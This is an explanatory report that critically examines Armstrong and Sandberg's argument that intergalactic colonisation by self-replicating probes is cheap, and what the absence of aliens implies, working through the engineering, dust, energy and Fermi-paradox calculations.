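# "Eternity in six hours": Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that intergalactic expansion is cheap

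## The puzzle, the argument and its assumptions about technology

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that travel between galaxies would take few resources for any civilisation that can already travel between stars. They were then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and calculated that a civilisation with solar collectors all around its star could launch self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach using the energy those collectors gather in about six hours. If they are right, aliens from millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way, but we have found no sign that any did.

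The paper builds on the Fermi paradox, the tension between the apparent likelihood of alien civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If one in a billion had produced an intelligent species, there would be hundreds, many on planets older than Earth. Even slow starships could settle the galaxy's disc in 50 million to one billion years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old.

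Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, used this puzzle to argue that aliens do not exist. He started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He then supposed that a species sends expeditions to its 100 nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, that each colony later does the same, and so on. The frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each colony paused for as long as a voyage takes. Hart also argued that a choice to stay at home could explain Fact A only if every species made that choice at every stage of its history, because a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy.

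In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with machines. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replication and imagined a probe that lands, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, observed that this avoids the cost and fragility of living crews. The species that starts the process also pays for only the first few probes. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) gives Tipler's estimate for filling the galaxy as 300 million years, which is far longer than Hart's figure but only about 3 per cent of the galaxy's age.

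Some writers object to the name "Fermi paradox". Gray, in *The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, points out that the physicist Enrico Fermi questioned whether interstellar travel was feasible but did not conclude that aliens do not exist. Gray would call the inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist" the Hart-Tipler argument. This report uses that name for the version confined to one galaxy. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) replies to Gray that the problem is just as hard under any name.

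In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) reframed the puzzle and applied it to humanity's own prospects. The Great Filter is whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter ends up as a civilisation spreading through space. It may lie before humanity's present stage (an early filter, such as a very improbable origin of life) or after it (a late filter, such as a tendency of technological species to destroy themselves).

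### The argument of 2013

Armstrong and Sandberg kept Tipler's machines and enlarged the territory. Their argument has five premises:

1. Engineers can build replicators, machines that copy themselves from raw material.
2. A civilisation can launch replicators towards other galaxies, and enough of them will survive the journey and stop at the far end.
3. One star supplies the energy for all the launches.
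4. Many galaxies lie close enough for probes launched from them to have reached the Milky Way by now.
5. At least one civilisation in those galaxies would have wanted to expand.

So the silence needs a stronger explanation than it would if only the Milky Way counted, because any explanation, whether rarity, extinction or lack of interest, has to cover millions of galaxies. This doesn't mean that aliens are absent from the universe. Premise 1 is tested below, premises 2 and 3 in the next section, and premises 4 and 5 in the section after that.

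Armstrong and Sandberg's paper exists as a 35-page preprint, dated 12 March 2013, and as a journal article on pages 1 to 13 of volume 89 of *Acta Astronautica*. SciTechDaily dates the article to 10 April 2013, while Oxford University's *Silence in the sky* announced it for the August/September issue. A commenter on an online forum reports that the journal version cut the preprint's eight-page section on the launch, including the dismantling of Mercury for building material, to a single paragraph. This is unconfirmed, and the difference in page count is weak support because a journal page holds more text than a preprint page. The published abstract still lists the construction of Dyson spheres, which surround a star with solar collectors, among the tasks that become feasible. All the figures given here for replicators, probes and energy come from the preprint.

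### Exploratory engineering and the 30-gram replicator

Nobody has the technology that the argument needs, so Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, a method they credit to the engineer Eric Drexler. It means working out what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build, without designing it in detail. Armstrong and Sandberg say that showing a machine to be compatible with physics is the easy part, and that judging when, how or whether anyone could build it is "far more subtle".

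Armstrong and Sandberg make two working assumptions about technology. The first is that, over the long term, humans can do under their own control anything that happens in nature. Living things copy themselves and brains think, so self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence should be available within the next few millennia, perhaps through engineered cells rather than robotics. The second is that humans can automate any task they can perform. Scale is then no obstacle, because machines that build machines need only time, material and energy.

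In the paper, a replicator is the self-copying payload that has to arrive. The probe is everything launched, which includes the replicator, its braking rocket and its fuel. The rocket's mass and the energy required grow in proportion to the replicator's mass, which Armstrong and Sandberg estimate in three steps to be 30 grams.

Armstrong and Sandberg begin with memory. A diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. The paper cites an estimate that all the world's data came to 2.4 × 10²¹ bits, which would fit in about a twentieth of a gram of such diamond. DNA, which already works as a storage medium, is less compact, at roughly 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, but the same data would still weigh under three grams. They conclude that the replicator's AI and blueprints need no more than a few grams.

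Armstrong and Sandberg next consider replicators in nature. The bacterium *E. coli* copies itself at a mass of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms. The smallest acorn weighs about one gram, and they describe it as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. Replicating on an asteroid would be harder than growing in soil, so they allow their replicator centipede-like legs, root-like structures for extracting minerals, and tools that plants lack, such as lasers. They write that a mass of 30 grams for such a replicator does not seem unreasonable.

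The last step is a fallback to a design for a self-reproducing starship that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980. It relied on nuclear fusion and only basic AI. Its replicating part weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg treat this design as an upper bound.

The memory estimate is sound, but memory was never the difficulty. The acorn is weaker evidence than it seems, because it grows in a biosphere that supplies water, air and prepared soil, and no natural organism builds itself out of bare rock in a vacuum. The first assumption therefore covers self-replication in general, but self-replication on an asteroid would need engineering that has no natural model. Freitas's design sets an upper bound on the mass only if it would work. The 30 grams are best read as a guess within an enormous range, since 500 tonnes is about 17 million times as much.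 The argument doesn't depend on this guess, because by the paper's own calculation the heavy version raises the collecting time from hours to thousands of years, which is still brief on a cosmic scale.

Present-day engineering offers some support. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) treats the technology as close at hand, and *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* describes work towards 3D-printing entire robotic machines from extraterrestrial material. The machines this research aims to build are much more like Freitas's than like an acorn.

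### High fan-out

Hart's colonies spread as a frontier, with each one settling its neighbours. Hanson later modelled this kind of frontier and concluded that competition between colonies would favour those that grab resources fastest and leave nothing behind. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes instead go directly from one origin to all the targets, an approach they call high fan-out.

Their reason is that, apart from the risk of collision, a probe bound for a far galaxy differs from one bound for a near galaxy only in how long it coasts between speeding up and slowing down. Hopping from colony to colony takes longer than flying direct, and during any delay the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach. A replicator that arrives in a new galaxy builds its own solar collectors and then sends probes to all that galaxy's stars almost at once. The civilisation can therefore reach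 every star it will ever reach in two or three stages, with perhaps a waypoint or two to get clear of the Milky Way's dust. So few stages leave the colonies little room to evolve away from the founders' intentions, so Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that Hanson's competitive rush would occur.

### Do copying errors stop the probes?

The most direct argument against self-replicating probes is in Axel Kowald's *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016). Kowald, a researcher on ageing at Newcastle University, borrowed the idea of an error catastrophe from cell biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are themselves partly made of protein, so they make the protein parts of the next ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation works worse than the last until protein production collapses. Above the threshold, where living cells normally operate, the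 error rate stabilises.

A probe's factory is in the same position. Its machines cut, weld and solder with limited accuracy, and they make the machines that will do this work next. The hardware can therefore get worse with each generation even if the blueprint stays free of errors.

Kowald illustrates this with what he calls a toy model. A probe's level of function after *n* generations is S(n) = qⁿ, where q is the share of function that survives each copying. The time to make the next copy is T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d), where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the level at which copying fails altogether. He sets q at 0.95, a loss of 5 per cent per generation, and S_d at 0.1. Copying takes 500 years at first and then slows. With stars five light years apart and probes moving at a hundredth of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. After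 45 generations function drops below S_d, so the expansion stops at 225 light years.

Since q is always less than one, breakdown is built into the model. Kowald knows this and grants that a probe above the threshold is possible in principle, but he argues that nobody would build one. In his view, accuracy takes time and extra hardware, distant stars offer little military or scientific return, and engineers who live for a few thousand years at most will prefer a fast, error-prone probe that explores the neighbourhood within their lifetimes.

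Wiley's earlier defence of replicators, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), answers only part of this. Wiley was replying to the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build replicators because a mutated one might multiply without limit. He pointed out that computers constantly refresh and correct their memories with almost no undetected errors, and that a simple checksum, a number that reveals whether data have changed, could stop a corrupted probe from reproducing. He added that exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, whereas a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without cancer. This comparison works only if copying a probe is at least as reliable as dividing a cell. More importantly, checksums don't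 protect against the errors Kowald describes, which are in a probe's hardware rather than its data.

Still, an intact blueprint helps a great deal. A factory can measure each part against it and scrap the bad ones, so a parent's flaws need not pass to its offspring. Kowald replies that inspection machines also have to be built. But they can be calibrated against things that do not wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a given kind of atom, so a stable error rate looks attainable if enough resources go into inspection.

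A different reply appeals to selection: bad copies die out and good ones multiply. The models usually cited for it deal with another danger, mutant probes that eat their ancestors. Simulations in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) found that large numbers of the original probes survive such predators. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that the mutants would feed on asteroids as well as on other probes. Their equations for the number of ancestors *x* and mutants *y* are:

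dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

α is the ancestors' growth rate, β and δ measure the effect of predation on each population, γ is the mutants' death rate, and B is the mutation rate. The new term, Ay, is the mutants' growth on ordinary raw material. When A exceeds γ, the ancestors die out and the mutants spread exponentially. So predation does not empty the galaxy of probes in either model. But neither model addresses Kowald's problem, in which every copy is slightly worse than its parent, so there are no better copies for selection to favor.

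High fan-out does affect the problem of probes losing function through repeated copying. At Kowald's loss of 5 per cent per copying, a third-generation probe still has 86 per cent of its function. Probes would fail within three generations only if they lost more than half their function at each copying.

That count is too generous, because each generation of colonies contains many generations of machines. One replicator arriving in a galaxy like the Milky Way has to produce some 250 billion probes, and the solar collectors to launch them. If its machines multiply by doubling, that takes 38 rounds of copying in a single system, which would reduce function to 14 per cent. Seven more rounds in the next system would end the line. If each factory instead makes a thousand copies of itself before it is retired, four rounds are enough and 81 per cent of function remains, provided the factory does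 not wear out while making them.

Such a factory would multiply more slowly, which is a serious drawback in Kowald's setting, where copying and travelling take 500 years each. But a journey between galaxies takes millions of years, so a few extra centuries of inspection hardly change the arrival date. The engineering half of his objection is therefore much weaker against Armstrong and Sandberg's probes. The half about lifespans is somewhat stronger, because no mortal engineer would see any return from another galaxy. However, it is a claim about what civilisations want, so it falls under premise 5 and, by Hart's condition, must hold for every civilisation.

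## Can the probes be launched, survive the journey and stop?

A replicator has to stop when it arrives, and this determines how heavy a probe must be. Large fixed machines near the home star can launch the probe, but there are none at the destination, so it has to carry its own means of slowing down.

### Braking

Armstrong and Sandberg give the probe a rocket, which slows it by firing exhaust forwards. The relativistic rocket equation links the speed lost, Δv, to the mass before the burn, m₀, and the mass left afterwards, m₁:

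Δv = c tanh(u ln(m₀/m₁))

Here c is the speed of light and u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c. If the fuel turns a fraction η of its mass into energy, then u = √(2η − η²). Rearranging the equation gives the mass ratio:

m₀/m₁ = exp(artanh(Δv/c) / u)

The fusion probe travels at 80 per cent of light speed. Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, turns 0.375 per cent of their mass into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that fuel makes up 95 per cent of the rocket, and that the rocket gradually feeds its own structure into the exhaust. These assumptions lower η to 0.00356 and give u = 0.0843. Since artanh(0.8) is 1.0986, the exponent is 13.03 and the mass ratio is about 450,000. The probe must therefore weigh about 14 tonnes at launch to deliver a 30-gram replicator.

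| Engine | Cruising speed | Exhaust speed (u) | Calculated launch mass | Mass the paper uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of c | 0.0397 | 31.1 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| Fusion | 80% of c | 0.0843 | 13.6 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Antimatter | 99% of c | 0.567 | 3.2 kg | 5 kg |

Because the exhaust speed is in the exponent, a small loss of efficiency makes the probe much heavier. If the fusion engine got 10 per cent less energy from its fuel, the probe's mass would double. With half the energy, it would rise to about 3,000 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their claim to be conservative may be weakest for the fission engine. They assume that it extracts 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum, while current reactor designs could reach a little over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the fission probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes.

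Crawford (2017), in *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes*, doubts that fission rockets could reach even a tenth of light speed. The most detailed fusion design in his review is Project Daedalus, a 1970s study of an uncrewed starship. It would have needed 50,000 tonnes of fuel to bring a vehicle of about 2,700 tonnes to 12 per cent of light speed. Those masses imply an exhaust speed of at most about 4 per cent of light speed, half of what Armstrong and Sandberg assume for fusion. With that engine, a probe braking from 80 per cent of light speed would weigh about 25 million tonnes, while one braking from 50 per cent would weigh only 28 tonnes. The slower case would therefore still work if fusion replaced fission, but the faster one would need a much better engine than the Daedalus design.

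The fuels need changing too. Tritium has a half-life of 12 years, so none would be left after a journey of millions of years. A mix of deuterium and helium-3, which Daedalus used, is stable and gives slightly more energy per kilogram than deuterium and tritium. Uranium-235, the fission fuel, has a half-life of about 700 million years, which is too short for journeys to the most distant galaxies.

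The size of the engine is a more serious difficulty. A rocket that finishes its burn at 30 grams needs a working engine that weighs only a few grams. Crawford points out that making a payload lighter than its propulsion system brings little advantage. If the replicator and the smallest workable engine together weighed 100 kilograms, the fusion probe would weigh 45,000 tonnes at launch.

A magnetic sail could avoid most of these problems by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field to slow the probe, which would then need little fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg leave sails out of their calculations to stay conservative. For the most distant galaxies only, they include a one-kilogram probe with no main rocket. As the universe expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, so it arrives slowly after a long enough journey.

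### Dust

At these speeds, a speck of dust can hit a probe with as much energy as an explosion. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe can survive an impact of about 800 kilojoules, the energy of a grenade blast, and can repair any lesser damage. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across, with a mass of 1.5 billionths of a gram, carries that much energy.

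The redundancy, R, is the number of probes launched per target so that, on average, one survives:

R = exp(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The probe's path contains dAρ dangerous grains on average, so the chance of meeting none is exp(−dAρ). R is one divided by that chance.

At 99 per cent of light speed, the farthest target is 4.09 gigaparsecs away, or about 13 billion light years. (The preprint's text has "megaParsecs", but its table gives the right figure.) With a cross-section of 1 cm² and 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ dangerous grains per cubic centimetre, R is about 31. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40 launches per galaxy "in order to guarantee that one arrives".

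If each probe has a 1 in 31 chance of arriving, 40 launches give a 73 per cent chance that at least one does, since all 40 fail with probability (1 − 1/31)⁴⁰, or 27 per cent. Raising the chance to 99 per cent would take about 140 launches. These figures are for the farthest galaxies, and nearer ones need fewer launches. Slower probes are more likely to arrive. The paper assumes two for each galaxy, and at 80 per cent of light speed its dust model gives a 93 per cent chance that at least one reaches even the farthest target.

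Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of their design. They warn that with ten times as much large dust, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Their formula gives a more mixed result. At 99 per cent of light speed, ten times the dust raises R for the farthest galaxies to about 10¹⁵, which is hopeless, but 40 launches would still be enough for any galaxy within 1.4 billion light years, and the Local Group is only a few million light years across. At 80 per cent of light speed, R for the farthest targets rises only to about 24, because only heavier, rarer grains can destroy a slower probe and its farthest targets are closer. The paper also takes its dust density from an upper limit, which astronomers set when they found no halo of scattered X-rays around a distant quasar.

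The assumed cross-section is much harder to defend. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe has a cross-section of 1 cm² while coasting and unfolds to brake. But at that cross-section, 35 tonnes of uranium would form a rod about 18 kilometres long, and 15 tonnes of frozen deuterium and tritium would form one about 600 kilometres long. A uranium rod with a cross-section of 100 cm² would be a more manageable 184 metres long, but at half of light speed, R for the farthest galaxies would rise from just over 1 to about 150. A compact block with a front of one square metre would hit a dangerous grain every 8 million light years on average, so it could reach only the nearest galaxies.

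Recent research on dust comes mainly from Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send gram-scale probes to the nearest stars at a fifth of light speed. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The Interaction of Relativistic Spacecrafts with the Interstellar Medium*, calculated that dust would erode about half a millimetre from the front of such a probe. Gas atoms would damage quartz to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre, and graphite much less. Their model probe is needle-shaped, for the same reason that Armstrong and Sandberg want a thin one. Long (2023), in *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles*, estimated that a shield 1.4 to 3 millimetres thick, making up 1 to 5 per cent of the probe's mass, would be enough for the trip.

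This suggests that shielding can handle gradual wear, at least over a few light years. But Long warns that a single grain could still disable the probe, and compares a hit to a rifle bullet. A grain of a billionth of a gram would carry about 1,800 joules at Starshot's speed, less than 1/400 of the energy Armstrong and Sandberg's probe is supposed to withstand. A rod weighing many tonnes could survive losing its front end to a grenade-sized blast, but it is bold to assume that a one-kilogram probe could survive a blast of that size. If the probe could withstand only 1,800 joules, dangerous grains would be about 160 times as common, and even a 1 cm² probe at half the speed of light would need an R of about 3,000 for the farthest galaxies.

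In the same dust model, a probe that can survive impacts with 100 times the energy faces only a forty-sixth as many dangerous grains, which offsets much of the added risk from a wider body. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention a light, disposable shield that would fly ahead and ionise incoming particles, so that a magnetic field on the probe could deflect them. A magnetic sail might help most, because it could slow the probe without tonnes of fuel. A probe of about a kilogram could then be a rod a few metres long with a cross-section of 1 cm².

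### The six hours

A rocket would be a very inefficient way to launch the probes, because it has to accelerate its own fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose fixed launchers such as coilguns, which use magnetic coils to accelerate an object along a barrel. In theory, these launchers can turn nearly all their energy into motion, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume an efficiency of 50 per cent.

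A 15-tonne fusion probe at 80 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules, more than humanity uses in a year. Probes at that speed could reach 762 million galaxies by the paper's count, which the next section explains. Sending two to each galaxy would require 1.52 billion probes, with a total kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors turn a third of this into usable power and the launchers pass on half of that, 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts goes into the probes. Dividing the total energy by this power gives 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

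| Probe | Kinetic energy of each | Number launched | Collecting time, 30-gram replicator | Collecting time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 4.87 × 10²⁰ J | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 8.99 × 10²⁰ J | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 2.74 × 10¹⁸ J | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ J | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

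The preprint gives a kinetic energy for the rocketless probe that is ten times too high, but the time it gives for collecting the launch energy is correct. The times for the antimatter rockets include making the fuel. This generously assumes that half the energy used to make the antimatter ends up in it.

The six hours in the title refers to the energy needed to launch the probes, not the time the launches would take. Accelerating the fusion probes at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, roughly the acceleration planned for Starshot, would require a coilgun with a barrel four times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams could launch the probes without a barrel, but a civilisation might still spread the launches over centuries.

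The energy estimate has a lot of room for error. If the engine and replicator together weighed 100 kilograms at the end of the burn, collecting the launch energy would take about two years instead of six hours. Sending probes only to clusters of galaxies, and spreading out from there, would cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

There isn't enough uranium for one entry in the table, fission probes carrying 500-tonne replicators. They would need about 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium-235, but at the abundance Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, the four rocky planets together would hold only about a thousandth that much uranium, counting all isotopes. The giant planets have plenty of deuterium and helium-3, so the fusion figure of 11,400 years is a better guide to how long launching heavy replicators would take.

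### Taking Mercury apart

All these times assume that the solar collectors are already in orbit, as a Dyson swarm of separate units. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it from Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

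Mining Mercury speeds up over time because the mined material becomes solar collectors, which power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power goes to lifting material into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. They also assume that half the material is suitable for collectors, and that turning it into collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

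On these assumptions, the first square kilometre supplies enough energy in five years to launch material for about 680 more. Six rounds of growth at that rate would surround the Sun. In the paper's simulation, the process takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass is launched in the last four years.

The 31 years begin when the first automated mine is running, so they exclude the time needed to invent it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the paper a striking example of exploratory engineering, but says almost nobody is estimating how long advanced AI would take to develop such technologies.

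Critics on an online forum raised two physical objections. One is that nobody can focus that much sunlight on so small a planet. Mirrors and lenses can't make a target brighter than the surface of the Sun. If they could, the target would get hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would be a perpetual motion machine. This limit is real, and mirrors alone could not deliver the power that the last years of the plan require.

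But the objection fails because the limit applies only to light that isn't converted into another form of energy. In the preprint, mirrors focus sunlight on power plants in space, which convert it into useful work and may beam the energy elsewhere. The power plants give off waste heat to cold space, which satisfies the second law of thermodynamics. The electricity they produce can drive lasers or microwave beams of any intensity, just as a laser on Earth can heat a small target well beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface.

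The objection about waste heat is much stronger. weverka, a commenter on the forum, argued that the machinery would melt unless it had an enormous radiator. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates at most

P = σAT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. weverka put the radiator at more than a billion times Mercury's surface area. That is too high, since at 2,000 kelvin about six million times the area could shed the Sun's entire output. It is still far more than one planet has.

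In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates how this affects the schedule. If Mercury received the Sun's full output as heat, its surface would reach 97,000 kelvin. The planet's main materials melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil by about 3,000, and the most heat-resistant compound known melts at around 4,000. The temperature the equipment can withstand therefore limits how much power it can use. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and thequantummilkman assumes that each joule of lifting produces one joule of waste heat. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the power goes into lifting, which implies up to nine joules of waste heat for each joule of lifting.

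| Surface temperature | Heat radiated | Time at 1 joule of heat per joule of lifting | Time at 9 joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 K | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ W | 850 years | 7,700 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ W | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | 53 years | 480 years |

The 31-year figure is therefore wrong for the design in the preprint. Even in the first row, the machinery would be working on molten rock. At 1,000 kelvin the ground would stay solid, but the job would take 14,000 to 120,000 years.

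One of the paper's two authors replied on the forum, granting that waste heat is not trivial and may slow concentrated mining. But he said he now prefers much lighter foil collectors, which would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it and Mercury could be left intact. His main worry was how to schedule the work, deciding how many machines of each kind to build at each stage.

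The foils he has in mind are statites, reflectors that stay up without orbiting because the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026) describes work by the engineer Colin McInnes showing that a "Dyson bubble" of large statites can be stable. Sunlight can support a perfect mirror only if it weighs less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, about 2,500 times lighter than the preprint's collectors. Enough of this foil to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about 6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, or 3 per cent of the mass of the asteroid belt. Even if the material came from Mercury, waste heat would add little delay, because the planet at 2,000 kelvin could shed the heat from lifting it in between 100 days and two and a half years.

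These delays, like those from slower copying, are small compared with journeys of millions or billions of years. The plan could even work without a swarm. Solar panels covering Mercury's surface would intercept about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. With the same losses as before, this could power all 1.52 billion fusion launches in about 1.5 million years, or roughly a thousand a year.

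## How many galaxies could have reached us, and what the silence shows

A probe that survives its journey may still never arrive, because the universe is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Astronomers allow for this with comoving distance, which stretches with the universe so that galaxies keep roughly fixed positions. If a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today, a probe that passes nearby galaxies at speed v covers comoving distance at the rate v/a(t), so it covers less each year. A coasting probe that leaves at half the speed of light also slows to 28 per cent of the speed of light by the time the universe has doubled in size. The total comoving distance it can cover is therefore limited, however long it travels.

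Armstrong and Sandberg calculated this limit for probes launched today and multiplied the volume within reach by the density of bright galaxies.

| Launch speed | Farthest reach | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% of c | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% of c | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

These counts are about a tenth higher than the paper's own distances and galaxy density imply, which is too little to matter.

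Armstrong and Sandberg then ran the equations backwards to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached the Milky Way by now. They went back as far as five billion years, citing an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the Milky Way that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

| Departure | 50% of c | 80% of c | 99% of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
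| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 3 billion years ago | 10.7 million | 38 million | 64.6 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

The speeds in this table appear to be speeds on arrival. A probe that arrives today at half the speed of light, after coasting for two billion years, must have left at 56 per cent of light speed. If probes left at 50 per cent instead, the number of galaxies that could have reached us falls from 2.57 million to about 1.8 million. At 99 per cent of light speed, the correction is only a few per cent.

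### A bound on expansion

Suppose that each of N galaxies had the same independent probability, q, of producing an expansion that has reached the Milky Way by now. The chance that none did is

P(silence) = (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ exp(−Nq)

The probability of silence drops below 5 per cent when Nq exceeds about 3, so silence disfavours any q above 3/N at the 95 per cent level. If we count only the Milky Way, N is 1 and the approximation fails. The exact formula then disfavours only values of q above 0.95, so silence is very weak evidence. The limit on q falls to about one in 860,000 with 2.57 million galaxies, and to one in 130 million with 388 million.

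Luck is a poor explanation for the silence when several million galaxies could have reached us. If each galaxy had a 10 per cent chance of producing an expansion, luck could explain why one galaxy produced none, but the chance that all of them produced none would be practically zero. The upper bound on q, the chance that a galaxy produces an expansion, doesn't show why q is small, because q combines the chances that life begins, becomes intelligent, survives, wants to expand and completes the journey.

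The assumption of independence is open to doubt. Suppose there is a probability w that some physical barrier, such as far more dust between galaxies than astronomers expect, stops every probe. The formula becomes

P(silence) = w + (1 − w) exp(−Nq)

where q is now the probability if there is no barrier. However large N is, the result never falls below w. Anyone who gives such a barrier a 10 per cent chance therefore cannot reject any value of q at the 95 per cent level. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a limit on technology would have to apply to everything that any species ever invents. This works against a collection of separate engineering difficulties, but a law of nature or the contents of intergalactic space would stop everyone at once.

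The calculation also assumes that we would notice any arrival. If we would notice only a share d of arrivals, the limit rises to 3/(Nd). With 2.57 million galaxies and a 1 per cent chance of noticing each arrival, the limit is about one in 8,600, still far stronger than one galaxy could provide. But this correction assumes that each arrival's chance of escaping notice is independent of the others, and some motives for expansion would lead civilisations to hide systematically.

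### Reasons to expand and reasons to hide

Armstrong and Sandberg give five motives for expanding:

- Some groups within a civilisation may want to colonise, such as utilitarians who hope to spread value across the universe, space enthusiasts or religious movements.
- Others, whether criminal or oppressed, may want to escape. A group that leaves fast enough for the edge of the reachable universe can never be caught.
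- The dominant group may want to stop both, and the surest way is to get there first.
- A civilisation may spread out so that no war or disaster can destroy all of it.
- It may take the universe to keep others from doing so, even if it has no use for the territory, because it expects its rivals to reason in the same way.

A common objection is that advanced aliens would prefer to stay at home. Armstrong and Sandberg reply, as Hart did, that a single exception is enough. Having more galaxies in reach strengthens this reply. If only one galaxy in 100,000 ever produced an exception that could reach us, there would still be about 26 among 2.57 million galaxies.

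However, the third and fifth motives do not lead to visible expansion. Probes sent to police other galaxies need very little energy and do not need to rebuild the galaxies they guard. Armstrong and Sandberg grant that such probes could stay unobtrusive indefinitely, and that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. If the first to arrive keeps everyone else out, and a share s of expanders are quiet, the probability of silence cannot fall below s, just as it could not fall below w. The bound on q then applies to loud expanders but hardly limits expansion in general.

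Armstrong and Sandberg accept that their result does little to weaken the idea that aliens are "already here". Unlike most explanations that rely on alien behaviour, this one needs only one early civilisation to give its probes lasting instructions. But it predicts the same sky as a universe with no aliens, so the silence cannot support it. It also needs instructions that stop rival probes but have so far let humanity broadcast and launch spacecraft.

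*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) concludes that searches for artefacts are more relevant to quiet machine expansion than searches for galaxies full of industry. It cites, for example, a proposal to look for alien technology in orbital images of the Moon.

### What infrared searches exclude

Large-scale energy use is harder to hide. A Dyson swarm eventually radiates most of the energy it collects as waste heat, whatever it uses that energy for, so swarms around many of a galaxy's stars would make the galaxy dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. A civilisation that uses the energy of an entire galaxy is Type III on the scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

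In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), R. L. Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies. They found none in which alien technology could be reprocessing more than 85 per cent of the starlight. They expected to lower this limit to 50 per cent once astronomers had checked 50 unusually bright candidates. Ordinary dust, which also glows in the infrared, prevented a tighter limit.

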